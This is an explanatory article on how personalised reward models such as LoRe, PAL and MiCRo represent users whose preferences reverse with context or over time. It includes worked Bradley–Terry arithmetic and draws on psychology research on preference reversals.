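# Context-dependent and contradictory user preferences in personalised language models, and whether prompt-conditioned reward functions can resolve them

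## How personalised reward models represent what a user wants

A personalised language model adapts its answers to the person using it, and one common way to build such a model is to learn from that person's choices between responses. Suppose a user named Ana wants four paragraphs on rivers, rock and undersea vents when she asks why the sea is salty, but only two or three sentences when she writes that she has fallen out with her sister and can't decide whether to call. A friend would soon learn this pattern. But someone who saw only her choices, without the questions, would find that she takes the long answer about half the time and might well conclude that she doesn't care about length.

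### From choices to scores

Developers train a reward model on many preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the model until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences, developers then tune the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

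A reward is a number and a choice is a yes or no, so something has to connect the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of responses A and B to prompt x, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the probability that the person picks A is 1 / (1 + e^−2), or 1 / 1.135, which is about 0.88. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a gap of −2 gives 0.12. Because only the gap matters, adding ten points to every response to the salt question would not change any prediction, and the model never has to compare an answer about salt with an answer about Ana's sister.

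Training infers rewards from the choices people made between pairs of responses. For each pair, the loss is log(1 + e^−gap), where the gap is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 2, and 2.13 when it is lower by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total loss across all pairs.

Standard practice fits one reward model to everyone's pooled preference pairs, which assumes that all the choices came from a single taste. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. The reward gap that best fits these data is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 in favour of directness. The gap would be the same if every annotator chose the direct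 answer 60% of the time, so the reward model cannot distinguish the two populations. A system that returns the highest-scoring response will always pick the direct one, which 40% of the annotators would have rejected. Gârbacea adds that the losses accumulate for people who are in the minority on several attributes at once, such as formality, detail and style.

This averaging is across people, but not necessarily across prompts. Because a shared reward model takes the prompt as input, it can learn that people in general like longer answers to factual questions, but not that Ana likes them and her colleague Ben does not.

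### Shared functions and personal weights

Training a separate reward model for each person would solve Ben's problem at an absurd price, since a reward model typically needs thousands of preference pairs. Reward factorization is a compromise. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, proposed closely related versions of it in the same year. Both write the reward of user u as

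r_u(x, y) = w_u · R(x, y)

x is the prompt and y is a response. R is the reward basis, a small set of learned reward functions that all users share. Given a prompt and a response, it returns one score per function. The user weights w_u, one for each function, determine how much that function counts for user u. The dot means to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

Suppose the basis has two functions, one rewarding thoroughness and the other economy. On the salt question, the long answer scores 3 points higher than the short one on thoroughness and 1 point lower on economy. These scores are the same for Ana and Ben, but their weights differ. Ana's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so her reward gap is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 1 = 2, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability of 0.88 that she chooses the long answer. Ben's weights are 0.1 and 0.9, so his gap is −0.6 and his probability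 of choosing the long answer is about 0.35.

In a real basis, the functions are whichever ones helped to fit the data, so a researcher has to work out afterwards what they respond to. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the responses that each function scored highest and lowest, and got labels such as "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness".

The idea comes from recommender systems, which represent users' rewards as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. Nearly all the cells are empty. If tastes share enough structure, the system can fill them in by combining a few patterns across the columns in different proportions for each user. For a language model, an "item" is a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many possible texts to list in a table. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the columns with a neural network that computes R(x, y) for any prompt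 x and response y. Shenfeld and colleagues do the same, with a network that receives the prompt and response joined together. The basis is prompt-conditioned in the sense that the same response can score differently under different prompts.

The two versions differ in which weights they allow. In LoRe, Bose and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to one, so a user's reward is a weighted average of the basis functions. Shenfeld and colleagues allow any weights, including negative ones, but discourage large values. Their version can therefore represent a user who dislikes elaborate answers with a negative weight on elaborateness, while LoRe needs another basis function that favours plain answers.

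Training learns the basis and the users' weights together. For each preference pair, it takes the difference between the basis scores of the chosen and rejected responses, multiplies it by that user's weights to get a gap, and applies the logistic loss given above. It then adjusts the shared network and every user's weights to reduce the total loss. Bose and colleagues divide each user's loss by the number of pairs that user supplied, so that prolific annotators don't dominate.

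The basis functions and weights are hard to fit together because they multiply each other, so infinitely many combinations give the same rewards. Doubling every basis score and halving every weight, for example, changes no prediction. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training from a random start gave unstable results, so they start from a singular value decomposition of the table of who preferred what. This standard technique approximates a large table by a few patterns. They then refine the result with a penalty on large weights. Their method needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. Few public data sets offer that, so they had to fill much of the table with judgments from language models simulating users.

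Adapting to a new user is much easier. The system freezes the basis and estimates only the user's weights, a step known as few-shot adaptation. With R fixed, this is a logistic regression with few parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 answers are enough. Their system chooses each question by selecting the pair of responses for which its current estimate of the user's preference is least certain. Both teams report that their models predict individual choices better than a single shared reward model does.

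After few-shot adaptation, the short list w_u holds everything the system has learned about Ana in particular. R determines how prompts change what counts as a good answer, and it was trained on other people's choices and fixed before she arrived.

A personalised reward can guide a language model's answers without a new model being trained for each user. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several candidate responses, the reward scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Guided decoding applies the reward while the model is still generating the response. A third option, which Bose and colleagues take from earlier work, is to train one language model per basis function and blend the models according to the user's weights.

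### Five kinds of contradiction

People use the phrase "contradictory preferences" for at least five different things, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Reward factorization was built to handle disagreement between users. Ana wants the long answer about salt and Ben wants the short one, but neither is inconsistent. Their choices conflict only when someone pools them, and giving each user separate weights removes the conflict.

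One person's preferences can reverse between settings. For example, a user may want long answers to factual questions but short ones to personal problems. In the notation above, the user stays the same, the prompt changes, and the gap between the long and the short response changes sign. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of simulated conversation histories, describes a researcher who wants a paper to stress classical methods when working with one co-author and computational methods when working with another. The paper calls such cases contrastive.

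Preferences also change over time. Suppose Ana takes an evening course in chemistry and begins to find the four paragraphs on salt tedious. Her old and new choices now conflict on the same question in the same setting. Kim and colleagues rightly separate these "changing" cases from the contrastive ones, because r_u(x, y) includes the prompt but not the date. Old pairs therefore count as much as recent ones unless someone discards or discounts them.

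A person's preferences can also form a cycle. For the same prompt, they may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward model that gives each response one score can represent this, because the score differences A − B, B − C and C − A must sum to zero and so can't all be positive. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, then C trails A by 2, and the Bradley–Terry model puts the chance of choosing C over A at 0.12. Giving each person their own weights doesn't help, and neither does conditioning on the prompt, because the prompt is the same in all three comparisons. A cycle in data pooled from several people doesn't necessarily mean that any one of them has cyclic preferences. If three people rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

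Random inconsistency occurs when a person answers the same question differently for no discernible reason. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who judges the same pair on two separate occasions will give different answers about 21% of the time when the reward gap is 2. Small samples can therefore mislead. If a person chooses a long answer to a question about salt and a short answer to one about a sister, the difference could reflect a reversal in preference or chance, and distinguishing the two requires repeated choices within each setting.

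Without prompts, names and dates, most of the differences in what users want disappear from the data, which then shows only that some choices favoured the long answer and others the short one. The prompt can distinguish a reversal in preference from noise if it shows the setting, but sometimes the user changed their mind because of context that appears nowhere in the input.

### Reversals in human choice

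Engineers could reasonably ask whether people like Ana are common enough to bother with. Psychologists have studied a related question for half a century, in slightly different terms. They usually use "preference reversal" to mean that a person's ranking of two options reverses when the method of asking changes.

Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth nine chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher selling price on the riskier one.

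Economists disliked this result because their theory assumes that people have a ranking that doesn't depend on how they are asked. David Grether and Charles Plott designed experiments to discredit the finding, with better incentives and controls for many possible artefacts, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when someone compares two chatbot answers.

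The same pattern appears with delayed payments. In a 1990 experiment that Slovic recounts, people chose $1,600 in a year and a half over $2,500 in five years 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time. *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024) reports a similar result for gains, with participants choosing the sooner reward in 74% of cases but bidding more for it in only 31%.

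Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering instead of recalling one they already had, and that different questions bring different reasons to mind. This matters for reward models because they learn almost entirely from choices. People give more weight to the attribute that seems most important when they choose between options than when they adjust one option until it matches the other. In a problem about road safety, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life, while the matching answers of other groups implied that only 4% would choose it. A reward model trained on pairs therefore learns what people favour when choosing, and might have learned something different from ratings of single responses.

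Intransitive preferences, which go round in a circle, look uncommon, however. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman analysed the gambling reversals, they found that only 10% of the patterns were intransitive. The other 90% came from the difference between choosing and pricing. This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes to describe people with reward scores, since a model could in principle take a difference between two situations as an input.

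Tversky and Simonson (1993), in *Context-Dependent Preferences*, also review evidence that the appeal of x relative to y often depends on whether a third option z is available. This need not be irrational. *Learning What to Want* (2015) uses a thought experiment of the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which a diner orders salmon, learns that the restaurant also serves frog legs, and switches to steak. The frog legs suggest that the kitchen is accomplished enough to make the steak worth having. A record of only the diner's two choices would leave out the frog legs, which explain the switch. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value*, argue more generally that a person who can estimate values only roughly, and who makes the best possible use of those estimates, will show reversals when new options appear.

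Not every reversal has this explanation. López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, suspected that people price bets differently because they usually price them one at a time, without the other bet in mind. Making the bets easier to compare did not reduce the reversals.

None of these experiments quite matches Ana's case. Most of them vary how people are asked or the options they are offered, and Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar. The length of a chatbot's answer is not that kind of choice. A closer match is the study of everyday listening in *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life*, in which Greb, Steffens and Schlotz (2019) followed 119 keen music listeners for ten days. A phone app asked them up to 14 times a day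 what they were listening to and what they were doing. On the 2,674 occasions when people had picked the music themselves, differences between people accounted for 16% of the variation in its character (how calm, fast, happy and so on), averaged over eight rating scales. The remaining 84% was variation within the same person from one occasion to the next.

The situation accounts for at most that 84%, which also includes passing whims and careless ratings. Still, a recommender using only each listener's average taste would have missed most of the variation. Greb and colleagues also found that the same change of situation affected people's choices differently. This finding matters more for personalisation. If everyone's preferences changed in the same way between factual and personal questions, one shared prompt-conditioned reward model could serve them all. Ana needs her own weights only because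 some people's preferences change in the opposite way or don't change.

Gârbacea holds that no static preference model can capture how one person's preferences shift with the situation. It is far from obvious that this rules out reward factorization, because Ana's static weights multiply functions that take the prompt as input, and the prompt usually shows whether she is asking about the sea or about her sister. The questions are whether a fixed w_u can follow a user whose priorities reverse between settings, which contradictions it still could not handle, and what the training data would have to contain. The evidence consists of mathematical argument, experiments with built-in reversals, tests on synthetic users, choices by real annotators, and simulated conversation histories.

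## What fixed user weights can and cannot express

Ana's weights stay the same when she turns from the sea to her sister, so if the model is to follow her, the change has to come from the basis functions. For a long response L and a short response S to prompt x, her reward gap is

w_u · R(x, L) − w_u · R(x, S) = w_u · [R(x, L) − R(x, S)]

Since w_u is constant, this gap can change sign only if the difference in square brackets changes with the prompt. Neither Bose and colleagues nor Shenfeld and colleagues work through this case. The results about reversals below follow from their formula and can be checked by hand, but they are not published theorems.

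### When constant weights can reverse

Suppose the basis functions score only the response, one for length and another for warmth. The long answer is 3 units longer than the short one and equally warm. The reward gap between them is then 3 times Ana's weight on length, whether she asked about salt or about the quarrel, so no choice of fixed weights can make her prefer the long answer for one question and the short answer for the other.

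When such a model is fitted to her choices, the weight on length depends on the mix of prompts. If half of her recorded choices concern facts and half concern personal problems, and all the pairs differ equally in length, the best-fitting weight on length is zero. If four in five concern facts, the best fit gives the long answer a probability of 0.8 under every prompt, so the system will favour long answers even about personal problems, where she prefers short ones.

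If one function instead depends on the prompt, it can add a point for each unit of length when the question is factual and subtract a point when it is personal. With Ana's weight fixed at 1, her gap is +3 for the salt question and −3 for the quarrel, so the Bradley–Terry model puts her chance of choosing the long answer at 0.95 and 0.05 respectively. Gârbacea's objection that no static model can capture such shifts therefore holds for the first basis but not the second.

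The result for response-only functions holds for attributes such as length and warmth, and for the same two texts placed under different prompts. But a network that takes the full response as input has more information, because an answer that mentions rivers and undersea vents nearly reveals the question. The network could learn to reward length in texts about oceans and penalise it in texts about sisters without receiving the prompt. This would fail for an answer like "Yes, but give it a few days", which fits many different questions.

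### Four users and two settings

A reward function that serves only Ana can encode the reversal in her preferences directly. But other people's preferences may reverse the other way, or not at all. We can write each person's preference for length as a pair of signs, the first for factual questions and the second for personal ones, where + means they prefer long answers and − means they prefer short ones. Ana is (+, −). For this example, suppose Ben now likes long answers to everything, (+, +). Cho likes short answers to everything, (−, −). Dee likes short answers to factual questions and long answers to personal ones, (−, +). With two kinds of question, these are the only possible patterns, apart from indifference.

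In the same notation, the basis function in the last example is (1, −1), because each extra unit of length adds a point under factual prompts and subtracts one under personal prompts. A user's gaps are the weighted sum of the basis functions' pairs.

A single function can't serve all four people. Changing its weight can only scale the pair or flip both signs together, so (1, −1) serves Ana with a positive weight and Dee with a negative one, but can't serve Ben or Cho. Two functions are enough if weights may be negative, as Shenfeld and colleagues allow. The simplest choice is (1, 0), which rewards length only under factual prompts, and (0, 1), which rewards length only under personal ones. Each user's weights are then their two signs.

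LoRe requires weights that are non-negative and sum to one, so a user can't turn a function upside down. Three functions solve the problem, for instance (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, −2):

| User | Preference for length (factual, personal) | Signed weights on (1, 0) and (0, 1) | LoRe weights on (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, −2) | Gaps under LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (+, −) | 1, −1 | 0, 0, 1 | (1, −2) |
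| Ben | (+, +) | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) |
| Cho | (−, −) | −1, −1 | 0, ½, ½ | (−½, −½) |
| Dee | (−, +) | −1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | (−2, 1) |

None of the three functions scores short answers higher in both settings, but Cho's weights produce that preference by averaging two functions that each penalise length in one setting twice as heavily as they reward it in the other. The resulting score gap is small, so when two answers differ by one unit of length, Cho would choose the shorter one only 62% of the time. Multiplying every basis score by four raises that to 88%. This needn't make the other three users more decisive, because equal weights of one third cancel the functions exactly, so moving any user's weights towards equality can offset the larger scores.

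Two functions would not be enough under LoRe's rule. Weights of p and 1 − p place every user on the straight segment between two points, and a straight line passes through at most three of a graph's four quadrants. Without Dee, two functions at (−1, −3) and (3, 1) would be enough, with Cho at the first, Ben at the second, and Ana at their average, (1, −1).

A single extra function is enough to make up for requiring user weights to be non-negative and sum to one, however large the basis is. If a set of functions serves a group of users with signed weights, we can add a function equal to minus the sum of the others and scale up the whole set until weights that meet the requirement reproduce the same rewards.

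Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, compared the two rules directly on 60 simulated users who all judged the same pool of responses. With one basis function, LoRe predicted 51% of held-out choices, which is chance, while a model with signed weights predicted 89%. With two functions, LoRe also reached 89%. The paper explains that one function with a signed weight can express the same preferences as that function and its mirror image with non-negative weights. Strictly, the sum-to-one rule also caps how strong a preference can be, but training can raise the cap by enlarging the scores. The rule does not require mirroring every function, though. Three functions are enough for the four users above, while mirroring would take four.

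The simulated users kept their tastes under every prompt, so the test covered users like Ben and Cho but none like Ana, whose tastes change with the prompt. The test may also have been easy. Each user had mixed likes and dislikes drawn from ten concepts, yet a single function with a sign for each user still got 89% right, which suggests that users disagreed mostly along one dimension.

The non-negative convention has persisted nonetheless. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) defines reward factorization with non-negative weights like LoRe's, and also attributes that form to Shenfeld and colleagues, whose weights can take either sign. The constraint uses up one basis function, which does no harm when there are functions to spare but matters to a developer trying to keep the basis as small as possible.

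Signed weights, however, are hard to interpret. The pair of functions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the same predictions for the four users as the pair (1, 1) and (1, −1). Ana's weights are 1 and −1 on the first pair, and 0 and 1 on the second, so a reader can't tell from the weights alone that her preference reverses. For this reason, Eldagla and colleagues interpret each user's complete reward rather than the individual functions. To find out whether Ana's preference reverses, a researcher has to compute her gap in each setting.

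### More settings and more attributes

Suppose there are S settings and A attributes, such as length, formality and humour, and let θ_u(s, a) be how much user u likes attribute a in setting s. S × A signed functions are always enough to express these preferences, one for each combination of setting and attribute. Each function scores its attribute in its own setting and returns zero in every other.

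If every pattern of likes and dislikes can occur, the model needs at least one basis function for each pair of setting and attribute. With fewer functions, some fixed weighted sum of the θs equals zero for every user the model can represent. A user whose likes and dislikes have the same signs as that sum's coefficients would make it positive, so the model can't represent that user. Four settings and three attributes allow 4,096 patterns and require 12 functions, or 13 under LoRe's rule.

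A reversal that all users share requires no extra function. If personal prompts flip everybody's taste for length, every user is like Ana or Dee, and the single function (1, −1) serves them all, just as (1, 1) would serve a population of users like Ben and Cho. More generally, if a change of setting multiplies each attribute's appeal by a factor that is the same for all users, then A functions are enough for any number of settings.

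Real populations probably fall somewhere in between. The music listeners whom Greb and colleagues followed responded differently to the same change of situation, which is evidence against the case that needs the fewest functions. But people's reversals needn't be independent either. If everyone who wants brief answers about family also wants brief answers about health, those two settings can share functions.

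Published systems are small by this measure. Bose and colleagues try several sizes between 2 and 50 functions and keep the one that best predicts a validation set. Shenfeld and colleagues found little improvement beyond six functions on PRISM, a data set of conversations with people in many countries, to which they had added judgments from language models. Six signed functions could handle every combination of three attributes and two settings. The limit of six may reflect the number of answers per user rather than the simplicity of people's tastes, because each user supplied 40 answers and every added function is another weight to estimate.

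### What a frozen embedding has to contain

So far the basis functions have been whatever the example needed, but a real system has to compute them from text. In their experiments, Bose and colleagues give the prompt and response together to an existing reward model and take its embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers from the layer before the final score. They keep that model frozen. The only shared part they train is a matrix A with one row per basis function, so that

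R(x, y) = A e(x, y)

where e(x, y) is the embedding. For ten functions, the matrix has 40,960 numbers, compared with more than two million in the two-layer networks of the rival methods they tested.

This economy can cost the model its ability to reverse. Suppose the embedding is a sum of one part that depends on the prompt and another that depends on the response, e(x, y) = p(x) + q(y). Then

A e(x, L) − A e(x, S) = A [p(x) + q(L)] − A [p(x) + q(S)] = A [q(L) − q(S)]

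The prompt term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so although R takes the prompt as an input, Ana's fixed weights rank a given pair of responses the same way whatever she asked. The same thing happens if a system embeds the prompt and the response separately and joins the two lists end to end, because the score is still a sum of a prompt term and a response term.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first is +1 for a factual prompt and −1 for a personal one, and the second is +1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. Subtracting the short response's embedding from the long one's gives (0, 2) under both prompts, so each row of A gives the same score for both. Now add a third number, the product of the first two. The differences become (0, 2, 2) for factual prompts and (0, 2, −2) for personal ones. A row that picks out the third number gives +2 and −2, which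 is what Ana needs. The embedding must already contain this product, or something equivalent, because a linear layer can't create it.

A non-linear layer can represent the interaction between a and b. When each is +1 or −1, their product equals |a + b| − 1, which a network with two hidden units can compute. Bose and colleagues describe two alternatives to their matrix that could build the interaction this way, though their reported experiments use the matrix. The first alternative is a small non-linear network on top of the frozen embedding, and the second is LoRA, which trains compact corrections to the earlier layers.

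Real embeddings are not simple sums. A reward model processes the prompt and response together and is trained to judge answers to particular questions, so its embedding must hold some information about how the two fit together. There is little evidence on whether that information includes anything like "long answer to a personal question". *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from reasoning problems and had reward models score the worked solution alone. This generally changed the score less than cutting other parts of the input did.

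Small changes in score limit the interaction, because the gap between two solutions' scores can't shift by more than the two changes added together. But a score is a single number computed from the embedding, which may hold information that the score doesn't use. A worked solution also tends to restate its problem, while advice about a sister often doesn't restate the question.

A more direct check would take little compute. For a long and a short response that could each follow either prompt, it would subtract the short one's embedding from the long one's under each prompt and compare the two differences. If the differences point in the same direction, no matrix or weights can produce a reversal on that pair. Otherwise, some row of A can, although a useful row would have to work for thousands of pairs.

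LoRe's published accuracies are in doubt, so they can't show whether frozen embeddings are good enough. Eldagla and colleagues found that the released code formatted chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as lists, so stray brackets and quotation marks revealed the right answer. When they formatted both alike, held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, level with the original reward model. They cite private correspondence in which the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy with the published figures to this formatting error.

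### Multiplying the prompt by the response

Another design builds the interaction into the model, so that it doesn't have to be in the embedding already. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, call it PAL-B. One network, f, reads only the response and returns a list of features. A set of K prototype functions, g_1 to g_K, read only the prompt. Each returns a list as long as f's, which determines how much each feature counts for that prompt. The user's weights blend the prototypes:

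r_u(x, y) = z_u(x) · f(y), where z_u(x) = w_1 g_1(x) + … + w_K g_K(x)

The reward gap between the long and short responses is z_u(x) · [f(L) − f(S)]. Because z_u(x) depends on the prompt and multiplies the difference between the responses' features, the prompt's effect can't cancel. If one feature is length, a prototype whose length entry is positive for factual prompts and negative for personal ones produces Ana's reversal. The weights follow LoRe's rule, so the four users again need three prototypes.

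Bose and colleagues note that PAL-B is a special case of their general formula, with R_k(x, y) = g_k(x) · f(y). This holds because the formula allows any network for R, but the linear version they tested can reproduce PAL-B only if the frozen embedding contains the right products. PAL-B is also limited because its f doesn't take the question as input. The model has to express everything about how well an answer fits the question, including whether it is relevant, as a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the question and the other from the answer alone.

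PAL-A, the other design in the paper, falls between the two. It gives each user a fixed ideal point in a space that represents prompt and response jointly, and predicts that the user will prefer the response closer to that point. In their mathematical analysis, Chen and colleagues assume that the mapping into this space is linear, which splits the comparison into a part shared by all users and a part that contains the user's weights. If the embedding is a sum of a prompt term and a response term, the prompt cancels out of the personal part but remains in the shared one.

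Changing the prompt therefore moves everyone's gap by the same amount. Suppose the gaps for factual questions are 1 for Ana, 3 for Ben and −1 for Cho, and personal prompts lower all of them by 2. The new gaps are −1, 1 and −3, so all three people get what they want. Dee's preferences still can't be met, because her gap would have to rise where Ana's falls.

Chen and colleagues recommend PAL-B as the default because they found that PAL-A could perform competitively in most settings but might take more engineering. One of their tests used summaries of Reddit posts, labelled so that a majority of users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. PAL-B correctly predicted 92.8% of new choices by users it had trained on, and 91.6% of those by new users who had each supplied ten choices. This shows that the model can separate users by the length they prefer, but no user in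 the data changed that preference from one post to the next.

The paper also acknowledges that PAL will not generalise to new users whose preferences are not a blend of its prototypes. For example, if only users like Ana and Ben took part in training, the prototypes might be (1, −1) and (1, 1). Every blend of those rewards length under factual prompts, so no weights would fit Cho or Dee. With signed weights, the same two prototypes would fit both of them, because Cho's preferences are the opposite of Ben's and Dee's are the opposite of Ana's.

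### Letting the weights depend on the prompt

Chen and colleagues describe PAL-B as a model in which the user's preference, z_u(x), changes with the prompt. An equally accurate description is that the user's weights never change and the functions g_k(x) · f(y) do. The equivalence is general. If a shared matrix M(x) converts a user's constant weights into weights for a particular prompt, then

[M(x) w_u] · R(x, y) = w_u · [M(x)ᵀ R(x, y)]

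and the bracket on the right is just another prompt-conditioned basis (ᵀ means that the matrix has its rows and columns exchanged). Much of the choice between prompt-dependent weights and prompt-dependent functions is a choice of notation.

The difference becomes real when a developer starts from ready-made functions that score only the response. Suppose there is just one, for length. What its weight depends on then decides which of the four users a single model can serve:

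| Weight on length | Users served |
|---|---|
| w_u, set by the user alone | Ben and Cho |
| h(x), set by the prompt alone | Any one of the four |
| w_u + h(x) | Ben, Cho and either Ana or Dee |
| w_u × h(x) | Ana and Dee, or Ben and Cho |
| w_u(x), free for every user and setting | All four |

Weights that depend on the prompt but are identical for all users give the reward h(x) · R(x, y), which does not depend on the user u. However elaborate h is, if Ana and Ben ask the same thing, the same response gets the same score for both. The system MiCRo uses a router, a network that sets the weights from the text of a request. A router can personalise the reward only if it also receives information about the user. Without that information, it can still improve the shared model, for example by learning that most people want less text when they are upset.

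The sum w_u + h(x) has the same limitation as the linear version of PAL-A: the prompt moves everyone the same way. The product can express a reversal that everyone shares. Routers commonly end in a softmax, which exponentiates a set of numbers and divides each result by the total of the results, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. Adding each user's own numbers to the router's output before this step does not give each user their own reversals, because exponentiating turns the sum into a product of a user term and a prompt term, and dividing by the total rescales the whole reward without changing its sign. With one function for length and another for brevity, such a router can fit Ben, Cho and only one of the other two.

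If a basis lacks personal reversals, only weights that depend jointly on the user and the prompt can add them. With S settings, each user then has S separate lists of A weights. The same numbers could instead be constant weights on S × A prompt-conditioned functions, so the two forms can express the same preferences and need the same amount of information about each person. If Ana's taste in one setting can't be predicted from her tastes in the others, the model needs at least one number that it can learn only from her choices in that setting.

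## Contradictions that the prompt does not explain

Ana's questions so far have shown which setting she is in. But suppose she types exactly the same prompt, "Why do sisters stop speaking?", in both settings. Six times in ten she is writing for a family magazine and wants the long answer. The other four times she is thinking about her own sister and wants the short one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. This includes the annotator's identity, the day of the week, the criterion the annotator had in mind and even random error. These need different remedies, so it helps to begin with Ana's case, where only the setting is missing.

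### One prompt, two settings

Let the reward gap between the long and short answers be +2 when Ana is writing her article and −2 when she is thinking about her sister. She then chooses the long answer with probability 0.881 in one setting and 0.119 in the other. Over many occasions, the rate is

0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576

Because the reward model receives the same prompt every time, it can give only one reward gap between long and short answers. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.576/0.424), or about 0.31, which describes someone who slightly prefers long answers, but Ana has a strong preference on every occasion.

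The best achievable loss is 0.68 nats (natural-log units) per choice, barely better than the 0.69 of a coin toss. If the model were also given the setting, the loss would be 0.37, all of it due to noise in Bradley–Terry choices. Adding basis functions, allowing negative weights or adding a router would not close this gap, because the model would still have only the same user and prompt as input.

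Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that each choice comes from one of K hidden groups, each with its own reward function, and show that a single Bradley–Terry model must have

loss ≥ 2ρK · E[Var(p_1, …, p_K)] + H

Here p_k is the probability that group k prefers the first response in a pair to the second, averaged over pairs that a language model writes for a given prompt. Var is the variance of p_k across the groups, and E averages that variance over prompts. H is the uncertainty that remains in people's choices once their group is known. The paper's diversity assumption is that, for any prompt, each group has at least probability ρ of having made the choice.

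Shen and colleagues are concerned with groups of people, but their proof requires only a hidden label, so it also applies to Ana's two settings. With K = 2 and ρ = 0.4, the variance is 0.145 and H is 0.37, which gives a lower bound of about 0.60 nats. The true value, 0.68 nats, is consistent with this bound.

The diversity assumption excludes the prompts used in the earlier examples. When Ana asks why the sea is salty, it is never a personal question, so one group has probability zero for that prompt, ρ is zero, and the variance term disappears. The theorem therefore applies to ambiguous prompts and doesn't conflict with the finding that prompt-conditioned reward functions can follow a preference reversal when the prompt reveals it.

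The variance term as stated fails when the language model draws both responses independently, as it does in the paper's set-up. Every pair is then as likely to appear in one order as in the other, so each group's average is exactly one half and the variance is zero however much the groups disagree. The calculation for Ana avoids this by always putting the long answer first. A general fix is to compute the variance for each pair separately and then average, which also removes one step from the proof.

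The error floor that the paper calls "irreducible error" also applies to the mixture that Shen and colleagues propose, which combines several reward models in proportions that depend on the prompt. The proof requires only that the prediction be the same for every group, and doesn't use the fact that it comes from a Bradley–Terry model. For Ana, the mixture would predict 0.576 and have a loss of 0.68, the same as the single model. However, the mixture can learn a separate reward function for each taste, which can be used when more information is available. MiCRo's second stage supplies some of this information by training the router on prompts with an attached statement of what the user wants.

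### How ordinary training averages over the missing setting

With two responses, the fitted reward follows the majority of choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that with more than two, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to fit any set of scores.

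Suppose Ana also sees a third response, a sympathetic paragraph that explains nothing. For her article, she ranks the long response first, the short one second and the sympathetic one last. For herself, she ranks the short one first, the sympathetic one second and the long one last. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume she always picks the response she ranks higher at the time, as people do in Siththaranjan and colleagues' model.

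| Response | Beats long | Beats short | Beats sympathetic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Short | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Sympathetic | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward ranks the short answer first, although Ana prefers the long answer to the short one 60% of the time. Without the sympathetic paragraph in the data, the long answer would rank first. The length the system favours therefore depends on a response that Ana never ranks first in either setting.

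Choices also don't show how much is at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training would teach the chatbot to leave it out, which would help the majority slightly and greatly harm the students who need the money. They prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Ana might barely mind a short answer for her article and be quite upset by four paragraphs on estrangement when she is missing her sister, but her choices would still split 60 to 40.

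Hidden context is not always this harmful. The same paper shows that, apart from some odd cases, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if the hidden context disturbs each response's value independently and with the same distribution. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting this condition, but a hidden reversal does not, because it raises one response's value while lowering the other's.

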